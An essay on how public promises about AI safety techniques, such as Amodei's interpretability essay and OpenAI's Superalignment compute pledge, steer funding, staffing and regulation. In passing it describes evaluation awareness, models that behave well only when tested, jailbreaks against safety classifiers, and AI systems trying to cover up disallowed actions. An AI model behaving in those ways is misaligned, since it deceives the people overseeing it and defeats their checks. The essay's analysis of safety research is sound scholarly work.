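# How promises about AI safety techniques shape research funding and regulation

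## What the sociology of expectations studies, and the safety techniques in question

AI safety research develops methods for making AI systems behave as people intend and for detecting when they do not. Much of the work falls under three headings. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings; scalable oversight helps people supervise tasks they cannot easily judge unaided; evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. No combination of these methods can yet establish that a highly capable AI system is safe. Companies, researchers and funders nonetheless make public claims about what the methods will achieve, and others act on those claims. A foundation may make a grant, for example, or a legislator may write a testing duty into a bill.

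A promissory expectation, or promise for short, is a public statement that a technique will deliver a stated benefit, and so gives others a reason to act now. The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines the effects of such statements. The term is neutral, since a promise may be sincere and may come true. Even then, it will have moved money and people before anyone could know the outcome.

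### Looking at the future

The field began with Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), which followed expectations at three scales: a single research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television, which represented western culture's general faith in technology. At AKZO, expectations shaped the project's research agenda and also protected the project. The membrane researchers formed a community around a technology that was still only a possibility. Van Lente's central claim was that promises turn into requirements, which the field calls the promise-requirement cycle.

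In 2002 scholars from sociology, economics and innovation studies set up the Expectations Network to study what they called the dynamics of expectations. The programme for the network's 2003 workshop in Utrecht covered genomics, nanotechnology, fuel cells and electronics, and included a session on whether hype followed by disappointment is a general phenomenon. Four of the people on that programme went on to write *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), an overview that much of the later literature cites. It defines expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities", a definition that *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) adopts. "Real time" means that the representation exists now, in a grant application or a company roadmap, so researchers can study it whatever becomes of the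 technology.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, described this as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. They studied how people had talked, over two decades or more, about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissue into people, rather than whether pig organs would one day relieve the shortage of human donors. Their sources were old documents, interviews with researchers, surgeons and policy staff, and focus groups with members of the public. They were especially interested in how people in a field use their memories of earlier enthusiasts' predictions when they frame the next one. The essay collection *Contested Futures* (2000) had already taken the same stance, and its contributors made no predictions about how the innovations they studied would turn out.

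The sociology of expectations studies statements about the future for their performativity, meaning their effect on present action and so on the future itself. Alvial-Palavicino's example is Moore's law, the expectation that computing power will keep rising while its cost falls. No law of physics guarantees this. For years an association of semiconductor companies and researchers issued a regular forecast of the next steps, and firms organised their work around it. A chip maker that expected its suppliers and rivals to keep up with the forecast had good reason to do the same, and their combined effort kept the forecast accurate.

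Alvial-Palavicino points out that Moore's law is an extreme case because the industry coordinated so tightly. Most expectations have looser effects and most never come true, but they still change the field. In *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes*, the introduction to a 2019 journal issue, Konrad and Böhle write that expectations usually mobilise people, legitimise what they do, give them direction and help them coordinate.

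Performativity is a wider idea than the self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton coined that older term in 1948 for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it, as Biggs (2011) recounts in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. The classic example, which Pierre-Benoît Joly repeats in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, is a rumour that a bank will fail. Depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A performative statement need not start out false or come true, and it can even help prevent what it predicts. Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law since the 1960s, and Alvial-Palavicino reads those predictions as self-negating because the expected end kept receding as the industry organised itself to postpone it.

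The sociology of expectations treats promises that came true and promises that failed alike. People who acted on a promise in 1990 did not know how things would stand in 2010, so the outcome cannot explain what they did. For the same reason, researchers cannot use this method to predict which AI safety techniques will work. Brown and Michael insist on separating representations of the future from actual events, and remark that the past is "littered with failed futures". Showing that a promise brought money to interpretability does not show whether interpretability deserved it, a question that technical evidence has to settle.

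According to Alvial-Palavicino, researchers can trace performativity only afterwards, by following how statements and the world changed in relation to each other, which makes young fields hard to study. Even then, researchers lack the most important comparison, between the chosen path and the neglected ones. Joly argues that options without early support tend to disappear, because a favoured technology improves through use and investment while its rivals do not. Nobody can then be sure that the chosen path was the most efficient, or refute the claim that a neglected one would have been better.

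The sociology of expectations is often discussed alongside the sociotechnical imaginary, a term that Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced for broad, collectively held visions of a desirable society that science and technology would help to bring about. An imaginary can be elastic as well as broad. Konrad and Böhle summarise a study of "personalised medicine" in Finland between 2005 and 2015, in which the label survived the whole decade but its content moved from better care for citizens towards economic gains from health data and technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) distinguishes the imaginary, which is the shared vision, from expectations, which are the particular claims that build and sustain it. A picture of universal prosperity through safe AI is an imaginary, while a statement that some tool will catch deceptive models is an expectation.

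The other neighbouring idea is the hype cycle, a chart that the consultancy Gartner made popular. Its curve has five phases. A possible breakthrough triggers publicity, expectations climb to an inflated peak and then fall into a trough of disillusionment, and a slower recovery leads to a plateau of productive use. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine observe in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies offer such models to help clients judge how far a technology has developed and when to invest, whereas sociologists of expectations study what the hype itself brings about. The curve also fits the record poorly. Alvial-Palavicino notes that high-temperature superconductivity went through one short, sharp burst of excitement in the 1980s, while fuel cells and AI have each been through several rounds of hype and disappointment without losing all credibility. Sociologists therefore tend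 to treat the chart as a folk theory that is itself worth studying, since investors who believe in the curve expect the slump and plan their exit before it comes.

### Interpretability, scalable oversight and evaluations

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training process has adjusted until the model produces useful text. Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers record the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer, and look for patterns in them. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from the activations whether, for instance, the model is processing a false statement. "Mechanistic" interpretability is more ambitious and tries to reverse-engineer the computation. One common method, the sparse autoencoder,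 rewrites each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a dictionary that may hold millions. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a city or a type of programming error. To test whether a feature contributes to a behaviour or merely accompanies it, researchers strengthen or suppress the feature and check whether the output changes. This work yields partial explanations of particular behaviours and some practical aids for monitoring and auditing models. Much of the computation remains unexplained, and researchers may label a feature wrongly. The larger hope is that inspectors could look inside a model that seems to behave perfectly and establish whether it is deceiving them.

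Scalable oversight addresses a weakness in how developers train models. In a standard procedure, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the main model to give answers that score well. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, but a reviewer who faces thousands of lines of code or a long technical argument may reward an answer that only looks right. Researchers try to help the reviewer, often with other AI systems. A critic model may point out flaws in an answer. In debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Other schemes break a hard question into parts that a person can check. Experimenters test these methods on questions with known answers, which they withhold from the judge, and compare the judge's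 accuracy with and without assistance. Assistance improves judgement in some of these experiments and does little in others, and developers already use AI feedback widely in training. The larger hope is that people could reliably supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiments do not show this, and it is hard to test because nobody has the correct answers for the tasks where people would most need such supervision.

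An evaluation gives a model tasks and scores what it does. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or give expert help with a dangerous pathogen. Other evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as whether it lies when a lie would help it finish a job. To bring out the model's full ability, testers may switch off its safeguards, supply software tools and allow repeated attempts. Developers publish many of the results when they release a model, and a bad result can lead them to add safeguards or hold the model back. Success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or tool. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave well in the test but differently elsewhere. Companies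 and governments hope evaluations will provide good enough evidence to decide whether a system is safe to develop further or release.

Several kinds of organisation have a stake in these techniques. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop all three and apply them to their own models. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pay for work at universities and nonprofits. State bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models and support research, and regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office oversee developers' legal duties.

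Researchers who study expectations often divide actors into those who offer visions of a technology and those who choose among those visions. *Back to the Future* (Suckert 2022), a review of sociological work on imagined futures, describes a study of hydrogen storage by Bakker, van Lente and Meeus that traced how expectations formed as the two groups dealt with each other. In AI safety the groups overlap. A company that promotes a technique also decides whether to rely on it, and a state institute that assesses other people's methods may have its own research programme to defend.

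### Studies of expectations about AI

Scholars have applied the sociology of expectations to AI as a whole, though the work is modest and uneven in its methods. The most substantial empirical study is Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which combined documents from earlier periods of AI enthusiasm with interviews of 25 specialists in the UK. The specialists complained that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to secure funds. Galanos questions the familiar story of "AI winters", the slumps of the mid-1970s and early 1990s, because AI is a bundle of applications, many of which kept developing while confidence in the field was low. In Galanos's account, hype moves from one social group to another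 more than it dies away. The interviews date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots brought AI to a mass public, so they are better evidence of how researchers deal with funders than of the current mood.

Barkett's material is more recent and much narrower, consisting of two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. Barkett finds that both writers deny being prophets while making prophecies, present the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the natural course of history, concede risks within an optimistic account, and imply that companies like their own are indispensable. The similarity is suggestive because the two are competitors with different attitudes to risk. But Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two texts cannot show that anybody believed them or acted on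 them. It therefore cannot establish performativity, which is a claim about action.

Other authors study hype, and they are less consistent in treating successful and failed promises alike. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support, and argues that such claims steer research towards some directions at the expense of others. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) traces hype partly to words that invite people to understand a technical system through their ideas of human intelligence and agency. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, coins the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation set so far in an undefined future that almost nobody can check them now. The term usefully describes how a promise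 can outlast disappointment. However, the paper also treats AGI as lacking demonstrated feasibility, a technical judgment that the analysis of promises cannot supply and that rapid progress in AI can overturn. An author must know that a claim goes beyond the evidence to call it hype, but can study it as an expectation without knowing this.

Safety is mostly a minor topic in this literature. Barkett discusses how the two chief executives handle risk, and Belsunces Gonçalves includes AI safety among the causes that venture capitalists use to present themselves as guardians of humanity's long-term survival. Few studies trace, for a particular safety technique, who promised what, who acted on it and what followed. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from other technologies and may not apply to AI safety. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, a background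 paper for one of the field's early workshops, reported that expectations behave differently from one domain to another and that nobody understood these differences well. Of their two cases, nanotechnology was a young, science-led field with revolutionary promises, while energy was an established sector in which whole departments routinely produced forecasts.

AI safety techniques do not resemble fuel cells or gene therapy very closely. Their promised benefit is protection from the dangers of another technology, and the company that promises this protection often builds that technology too. A finding about fuel cells or gene therapy can suggest what to look for in interpretability or evaluations, but only evidence from AI can show that the same thing happened there.

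## What counts as a promise about a safety technique

In everyday English, a promise puts its maker under an obligation, but sociologists of expectations use the word more loosely. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) describes an argument that arose from this difference. The researcher David Keith had written that solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, was cheap and technically easy. When Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science and technology, cited this as a promise, Keith was unsure what he had promised. The writer Oliver Morton objected that the word implies a moral lapse if things turn out otherwise. Nerlich attributes the disagreement to sociologists connecting promises with potential rather than obligation. The sociological sense suits a study of effects, since a statement can influence funding whether or not anyone feels bound by it.

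A promise about a safety technique includes the technique, a benefit and a reason to act. Most also include a date and some conditions, such as more staff or more time, and promises without these are harder to check later. Listeners judge a claim partly by who makes it and what that person stands to gain. The speaker may make a request of listeners openly, as in a call for funding, or imply it, as when a company wants the public to trust its safeguards.

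Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, treat a promise as a relation between the people who make it and the people who must decide whether to believe it. An imaginary, by contrast, does not depend on that division. Their definition of a promise covers all the statements, experiments, investments and alliances through which promoters win support. Confining the term to the statement lets researchers compare what someone said with what other people did next. Borup and Konrad add that expectations often contain a script for how users, developers and others should act.

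### Amodei's essay

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has all of these parts and an unusually detailed script. The technique is mechanistic interpretability. Amodei compares the goal to a highly accurate MRI scanner that would show a model's inner workings. A developer would scan a model for a tendency to lie or seek power, or for weak points in its safeguards, then train it to correct the faults and scan it again to check whether the training had worked.

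The essay gives two dates for similar achievements. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's own goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, three to eight years sooner. Perhaps Amodei had a lower standard in mind for 2027, or less advanced models. The company may also have set a goal that it does not firmly expect to reach, and Amodei expresses confidence only in the later date. The goal is hard to check because "most" implies a total, and nobody has a full list of the problems a model might have.

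Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The scanner would probably come too late on that timeline, so he asked others to speed up the work or give it more time.

He writes that researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits, especially neuroscientists, should consider working on interpretability, and mentions that Anthropic is hiring. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, and warns competitors that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. He thinks governments should make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He doesn't think governments should require these tests yet, because the practice is so undeveloped that nobody knows what a law should require. He also wants them to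 restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two. They could use part of that time to get interpretability to work.

Amodei says these measures would be good ideas anyway and that he had long supported export controls, which makes the essay's influence hard to isolate. A legislator who votes for chip controls may have accepted Amodei's account of interpretability or may just want to slow China down. The requests can also change while the technique and its benefit stay the same. In 2025 Amodei doubted that even companies within democracies could slow down to address risk unless truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. By September 2026 he was arguing for a slower pace in a new essay. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) calls that essay a real reversal.

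### Neighbouring kinds of statement

A forecast estimates what will happen, and the forecaster may want nothing from the reader. But a forecast can also influence what happens, as the semiconductor industry's forecasts did for Moore's law. Amodei's bet on five to ten years is a borderline case. It would be a forecast in a table of expert predictions, but Amodei uses it in the essay to support a list of requests, which makes it a promise.

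A research aim is what researchers are trying to find out or build. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says that proponents of the field's "ambitious" branch want a predictive theory of a model's internal algorithms. They can have this aim without expecting to achieve it soon, or at all. Amodei's "long-run aspiration" of a model scan also sounds like an aim, but he gives it a date and favourable odds.

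A resource pledge is a promise to supply money, staff or computing power, and supplying them is enough to keep it. Amodei writes that Anthropic is "doubling down on interpretability", a pledge without a figure, and announces the 2027 goal in the same sentence. Anthropic could keep the pledge but miss the goal. OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment project also paired a pledge of computing power with a deadline for results.

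A conditional commitment depends on a trigger. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that OpenAI introduced tighter controls on its training and testing in August 2026, partly because an unreleased model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. A company can honour such a commitment with the techniques it already has. A less clear example is in Amodei's essay, where he thinks it likely that model scans will be a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4, a tier in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. This statement has a trigger and a measure, but "likely" is not a commitment and the measure did not yet exist, so it is better to call it a promise that a future commitment will be possible.

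Broad visions are harder to separate from promises because speakers use the words loosely. In an August 2026 post quoted by Kahn, Amodei conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and Kahn gives curing cancer as an example of what they would have to deliver. A cure for cancer is a definite benefit, but the statement has no particular technique or date attached, so it is closer to a vision of what AI will do for humanity. It also concerns AI in general rather than a way of making AI safe.

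### Two contrasting cases

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) include a much narrower promise about evaluations. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, in this case classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already paid outsiders to report jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and the new method had to find at least as much as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal by its target date of 1 January 2027.

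Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had reached the goal early. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The company judged its own success, but readers knew in advance what the comparison would be and could picture what failure would look like. They cannot do that with a promise about "most model problems". The promise was also limited, since a good method for finding holes in a safeguard does not mean the safeguard has few holes.

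Amodei's essay barely makes a promise about scalable oversight. It gives the technique a role but attaches no date or odds to it and asks nobody to invest in it. A footnote groups scalable oversight with the usual methods of training a model to behave well. Amodei compares those methods to a training set, the examples from which a model learns, and interpretability to a test set, the examples developers hold back to check whether it has learned. He wants this independent check because training might teach a model merely to appear aligned. The footnote also adds a condition to his larger promise about interpretability. He argues that developers should be very hesitant to train models on the output of interpretability tools, because the tools would then no longer provide an independent check.

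### Novelty and credibility

In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly explains why large technological promises come under strain. Promoters have to persuade people that a problem is urgent and that the new technology will solve it. If they succeed, the technology becomes what the sociologist Michel Callon calls an "obligatory passage point", something that everyone who wants the problem solved must go through. To make it one, promoters usually have to dismiss the alternatives. Molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops, for instance, presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with little left to offer. The new technology therefore has to look radically different from existing ones.

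A promise also has to look credible, and Joly and Le Renard point out that credibility comes from experience, which a radically new technology lacks. Experience from elsewhere can help. When French officials, agronomists and farmers' leaders promoted hybrid maize after the Second World War, they could import American seed and organise field trials before French breeders had developed their own varieties. Joly also describes a solution in which promoters tell investors that a technology is brand new and tell a worried public that it is nothing unusual, but this is riskier because people who hear both versions may stop trusting either.

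Amodei's case for novelty begins with our ignorance of how AI works, which he calls essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He also compares looking for deception by interacting with a model to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. This plays down behavioural tests, the obvious alternative, much as the molecular biologists played down plant breeding. Amodei does grant that such tests have some use and that interpretability is not the only tool. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability". If so, interpretability is necessary, but it may still fail or prove insufficient. The same paper calls translating a model's internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck.

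Amodei cites results to make his claims credible. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Its researchers had also begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that work together. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which leads to Austin. In a separate exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools.

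The MRI comparison is generous because it lends a new technique the reputation of a familiar instrument. Doctors learned to read scans by checking them against diseases they could confirm in other ways. In 2025, Amodei himself saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real use, and colleagues had planted the fault in the exercise. Researchers now have more real cases to study. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes investigations of real incidents, including attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions.

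Joly holds that a promise needs the backing of a core group of specialists to withstand opposition. Interpretability has many supporters, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports significant doubts about whether anyone can find the one true algorithm behind a model's behaviour, and a shift towards explanations useful for a particular purpose. Amodei also complains of cultural resistance in universities. But a working scanner might not need a complete theory, so these doubts count more against the ambitious research aim than against the benefit Amodei promises.

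The essay also contains something like Joly's double story. Amodei tells potential recruits that the field seems "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", and tells governments that the practice is too "nascent and undeveloped" to mandate. Both can be true, since a field may be close to a breakthrough and still have no procedure a law could specify. Together, the two statements encourage people to invest now and regulate the technique later. That suits Anthropic, which leads in interpretability, although the disclosure rules Amodei wants would bind it too. None of this shows that either statement is insincere.

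### What happens to the hedges

Amodei hedges a good deal. He sees "a real chance of success", calls the task Herculean, makes his bet conditional on the field's current trajectory, and worries that there may not be even five years to do it. The worry about time strengthens his request because it is a reason to start sooner. The other hedges make success sound less likely, but a foundation that puts the chance at 30 per cent may still make a grant if the benefit would be large enough. A hedged statement can therefore work as a promise, and specialists who distrust certainty may find it more persuasive than a confident one.

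Some articles that repeated the claim kept its hedges better than others. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, presented the date as a goal for closing the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them. TechCrunch's *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models* also had 2027 in its headline, but its opening lines stayed close to Amodei's wording and noted that he acknowledged the challenge. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic Aims to Demystify AI Black Boxes by 2027* (2025) described a "bold plan" to make models significantly more transparent.

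All three outlets wrote that Anthropic "wants" or "aims" to do this, and none stated in its headline that Anthropic will. They changed the promised benefit more. Decoding AI suggests complete understanding, which is more than detecting most problems, while making it "significantly more transparent" is less than detecting them. All three headlines include the 2027 date but omit the five to ten years, the only timeframe to which Amodei had attached odds. Academic writing was sometimes bolder than the press. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models that also summarises Amodei's argument, says recent breakthroughs suggest that a detailed "map" of a model's internal cognition is "now within reach".

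Keith's remark about geoengineering lost its context in a similar way. Stilgoe quoted a passage from Keith's book without the warning about the dangers that followed it, so someone who read only the extract could have taken it as encouragement.

Scientists sometimes contribute to exaggerated press coverage. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes Ulrike Felt's study of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductivity in the late 1980s. American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and a race with Japan, while Swiss, German and Austrian papers focused more on technical details. Felt found that scientists under financial pressure had helped to produce the success stories, because publicity improved their position with funders. That finding concerns physics and may not carry over to AI, but the image of opening the black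 box, which TechCrunch put in its headline, does come from Amodei's essay. The headlines show that his statement spread, but not that anyone acted on it.

### An agenda that claims only to be worth trying

Suppose a research group writes that it does not know whether its method will detect deception, but that the method is worth trying. The group names a technique and a possible benefit, and implicitly asks for support, but it does not claim that the benefit will come.

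This could still be called a promise. A method is worth trying only if it has some chance of success and success would matter, so a funder could treat the statement as Amodei's bet with a lower chance of success. Admitting ignorance may even help win support. Brown (2006), in *Shifting tenses*, discusses a study by Moreira and Palladino of stem cell trials for Parkinson's disease, and notes that uncertainty can be a reason either to stop supporting a line of work or to continue in the hope of finding out.

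But almost every grant application claims at least this much, so a definition that included it would cover nearly all research. The group's method could also fail without proving the group wrong, since many things worth trying do not work. By contrast, Amodei will have lost his bet if interpretability still cannot reliably diagnose advanced models in 2035. A practical test, then, is whether the technique's failure would count against the statement. By that test, the modest agenda is a research aim, even if it attracts money. It becomes a promise when somebody, perhaps a funder announcing the grant rather than a member of the group, adds that the method is expected to succeed.

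Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term focus on fully understanding models, and towards research that it believes is "likely to impact AI safety work" immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The statement is cautious and the benefit it describes is small, but it is still a promise, because readers can ask in mid-2028 whether the research had an impact, though the vagueness of "impact" gives the team a good deal of room to say that it did.

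## How promises bring in money, people and computing power

A promise brings in resources only if other people respond to it. The classic account of how they respond is *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), in which van Lente and Arie Rip develop the membrane case from van Lente's thesis. Membranes are thin barriers that let only some substances through. Engineers used them for separate jobs, such as taking salt out of seawater and cleaning the blood of kidney patients, before many people spoke of "membrane technology" as a single field. Van Lente and Rip argue that people first claimed these uses had a common future, and that research programmes and professional networks then formed under the shared name.

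### From promise to requirement

The promise-requirement cycle starts when someone makes a public promise, for instance that membranes will separate chemicals using much less energy than distillation. At this stage the claim is still vague and easy to make.

Once the promise circulates, others have to decide how to respond. A chemical company, for example, can invest, wait, or conclude that the idea is wrong. If a competitor has already started work, the company's managers may have to justify doing nothing. This can happen even if they don't believe the promise, as long as ignoring it would be too risky.

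As people discuss the promise, they turn it into a research agenda. Membranes clog, wear out and cost too much, so anyone who wants the energy savings needs a membrane that resists clogging, and developing one becomes a research task. A funder who accepts the agenda may give researchers a protected space, meaning money and time to work on something that isn't yet profitable, with some shelter from the tests an established technology would face. The Dutch government set up a membrane research programme of this kind in the 1980s.

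Researchers whose funding is protected have to report progress and meet targets, and the officials who defended the spending want results. Others now expect the researchers to deliver what they once offered as a possibility. If they meet some of the targets, they can make a more specific promise and start another round. The gap between the promise and the working technology may shrink from round to round, though it doesn't always.

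### OpenAI's Superalignment project

In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a new OpenAI team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control it. Their goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years".

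The team planned to build an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work. Scalable oversight would help train this system on tasks that people find hard to judge. To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and, using interpretability, for "problematic internals". Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods caught the worst cases. Like "membrane technology", "Superalignment" was a new name for a group of existing research topics, and some of the team's members came from OpenAI's previous alignment team.

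Sutskever and Leike conceded that they were "not guaranteed to succeed". They were optimistic because early experiments had gone well, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems in existing models. They defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. This standard is demanding, but it depends on the judgement of people who might never agree.

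Liron Shapira, the founder of a company called Relationship Hero, argued in The Information that month that OpenAI should pause instead of trying to harness such systems. In December 2023, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a partner. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to university labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The topics included scalable oversight and interpretability, and one possible use of interpretability was an "AI lie detector". OpenAI justified the programme by calling alignment "solvable with a concerted effort".

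OpenAI promised to solve alignment and separately pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

The pledge was hard to interpret. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. If OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023, the team could have used 20 chips throughout under the first reading and five under the second. OpenAI could also have supplied 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under any of these readings, the pledge was a fixed quantity, so it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips.

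Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. Its allocation in the company's quarterly budget was much smaller, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. All six spoke anonymously, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike supported their main point under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

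After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people and gave them other work in the company. The project had lasted ten months. The sources said the team had repeatedly asked for chips and not received them. OpenAI might have argued that other teams' work counted towards the 20 per cent, since its announcement dedicated that computing power to solving the problem and said many teams would contribute. It might also have argued that most of the computing power was due later, but chips supplied after the team was dissolved would not have helped it.

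Superalignment went through the early steps of the cycle quickly. OpenAI made the promise publicly, people responded, and an agenda and a grant programme followed. The protected space was the weak part, because OpenAI was both the promoter and the main funder, and the team had to compete for chips with the company's products and other research. In the membrane case, a government could pay for research that others had promised. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, and he stopped working at the company after he voted to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Five of the sources said the chip shortage then got worse, though another said it had existed from the start.

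Because of the chip shortage, the team's closure after ten months is little evidence of how hard the problem is. If a fully equipped team had worked until 2027 and failed, that would have been some evidence that the problem was harder than Sutskever and Leike thought. Parts of the agenda continued at Anthropic, where Leike moved later in May 2024 to work on scalable oversight and automated alignment research.

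### What OpenAI organised afterwards

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by describing an approach that, as Kahn reports, emphasised testing models in development much more than theories for controlling future ones. The company has reorganised its safety staff several times since. The Mission Alignment team, which lasted from 2024 until early 2026, does not seem to have been Superalignment's successor, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it that. Superalignment was a technical research project. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Mission Alignment had seven members and existed to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone.

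In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whom it named vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Critics quoted by The Next Web said that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less power to delay a launch.

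The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it. The disagreement is partly about wording, because both sides describe senior staff taking charge of separate subjects such as cybersecurity and biology (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (CTech, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*). The company's stated aim has therefore moved from solving alignment by a given year towards building safety work into the development of each model.

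In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training of advanced models and introduced new monitoring. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power needed. The 2023 pledge also used the figure of 20 per cent, but it was for research into controlling superintelligence. The new system watches models for dangerous behaviour as they work, so it does not fulfil that pledge. The two percentages are also calculated from different totals. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives the overhead relative to the monitored workloads, but then likens it to setting aside a fifth of a computing cluster. If a job needs 100 chips and its monitoring needs another 20, monitoring takes a sixth of the total rather than a fifth, and it takes a smaller share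 of the whole company's computing power if some jobs run unmonitored.

OpenAI has also brought in more outsiders. Its Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives external researchers a stipend, technical support and access to its models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). In November the company let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire begin assessments on its premises. They will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such duties come with a protected space, although here they apply to both the assessors and the company.

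### The funders and their reasons

Most funders announce a single sum for many kinds of research, so it is hard to tell how much goes to interpretability, scalable oversight or evaluations. Announcements also mix money already spent with money the funder intends to spend over several years. The sums below give a sense of scale, but adding them up would be a mistake.

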